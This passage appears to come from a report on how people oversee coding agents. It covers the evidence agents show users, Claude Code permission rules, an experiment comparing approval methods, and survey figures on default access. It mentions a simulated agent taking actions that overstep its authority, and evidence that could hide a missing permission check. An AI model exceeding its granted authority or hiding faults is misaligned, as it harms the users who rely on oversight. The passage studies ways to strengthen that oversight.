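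Wang and colleagues argue that agents should also choose evidence to suit the task and the person. Someone who asks for a web page could see the page, while someone who asks for a data analysis could read how the agent handled missing values. Experienced developers may want code details, while beginners may want a plain explanation. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as how often a person's verdict is correct, so evidence that only makes people feel sure wouldn't improve it.

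This is an argument rather than a result from a user study. The agent also has to choose evidence that suits what could go wrong, because evidence that suits the person can still leave the fault hidden. A preview of Ana's profile page would show her a working form but not the missing permission check. To reveal that, the agent would have to show her what happens when one user tries to edit another's profile.

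### Settings and defaults

More settings let developers fit an agent to their work, but also give them more ways to misjudge a risk. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. For 43%, the rules covered general tools such as Python, which in practice can run almost anything. A developer who writes such a rule to avoid a repeated question may not realise how much she has allowed, though auto mode ignores rules this broad.

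Writing rules in advance may not be much better than answering requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote their own policies. The policies blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's authority than either other method did. The policy writers had set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overstepping actions when asked.

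Defaults can cover the cases where developers largely agree. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read files, while 62% would never let it see sensitive data. By default, an agent could therefore read ordinary project files freely but not passwords. Deletion is better left to a setting, since 69% were less willing to allow it but only 23% ruled it out.
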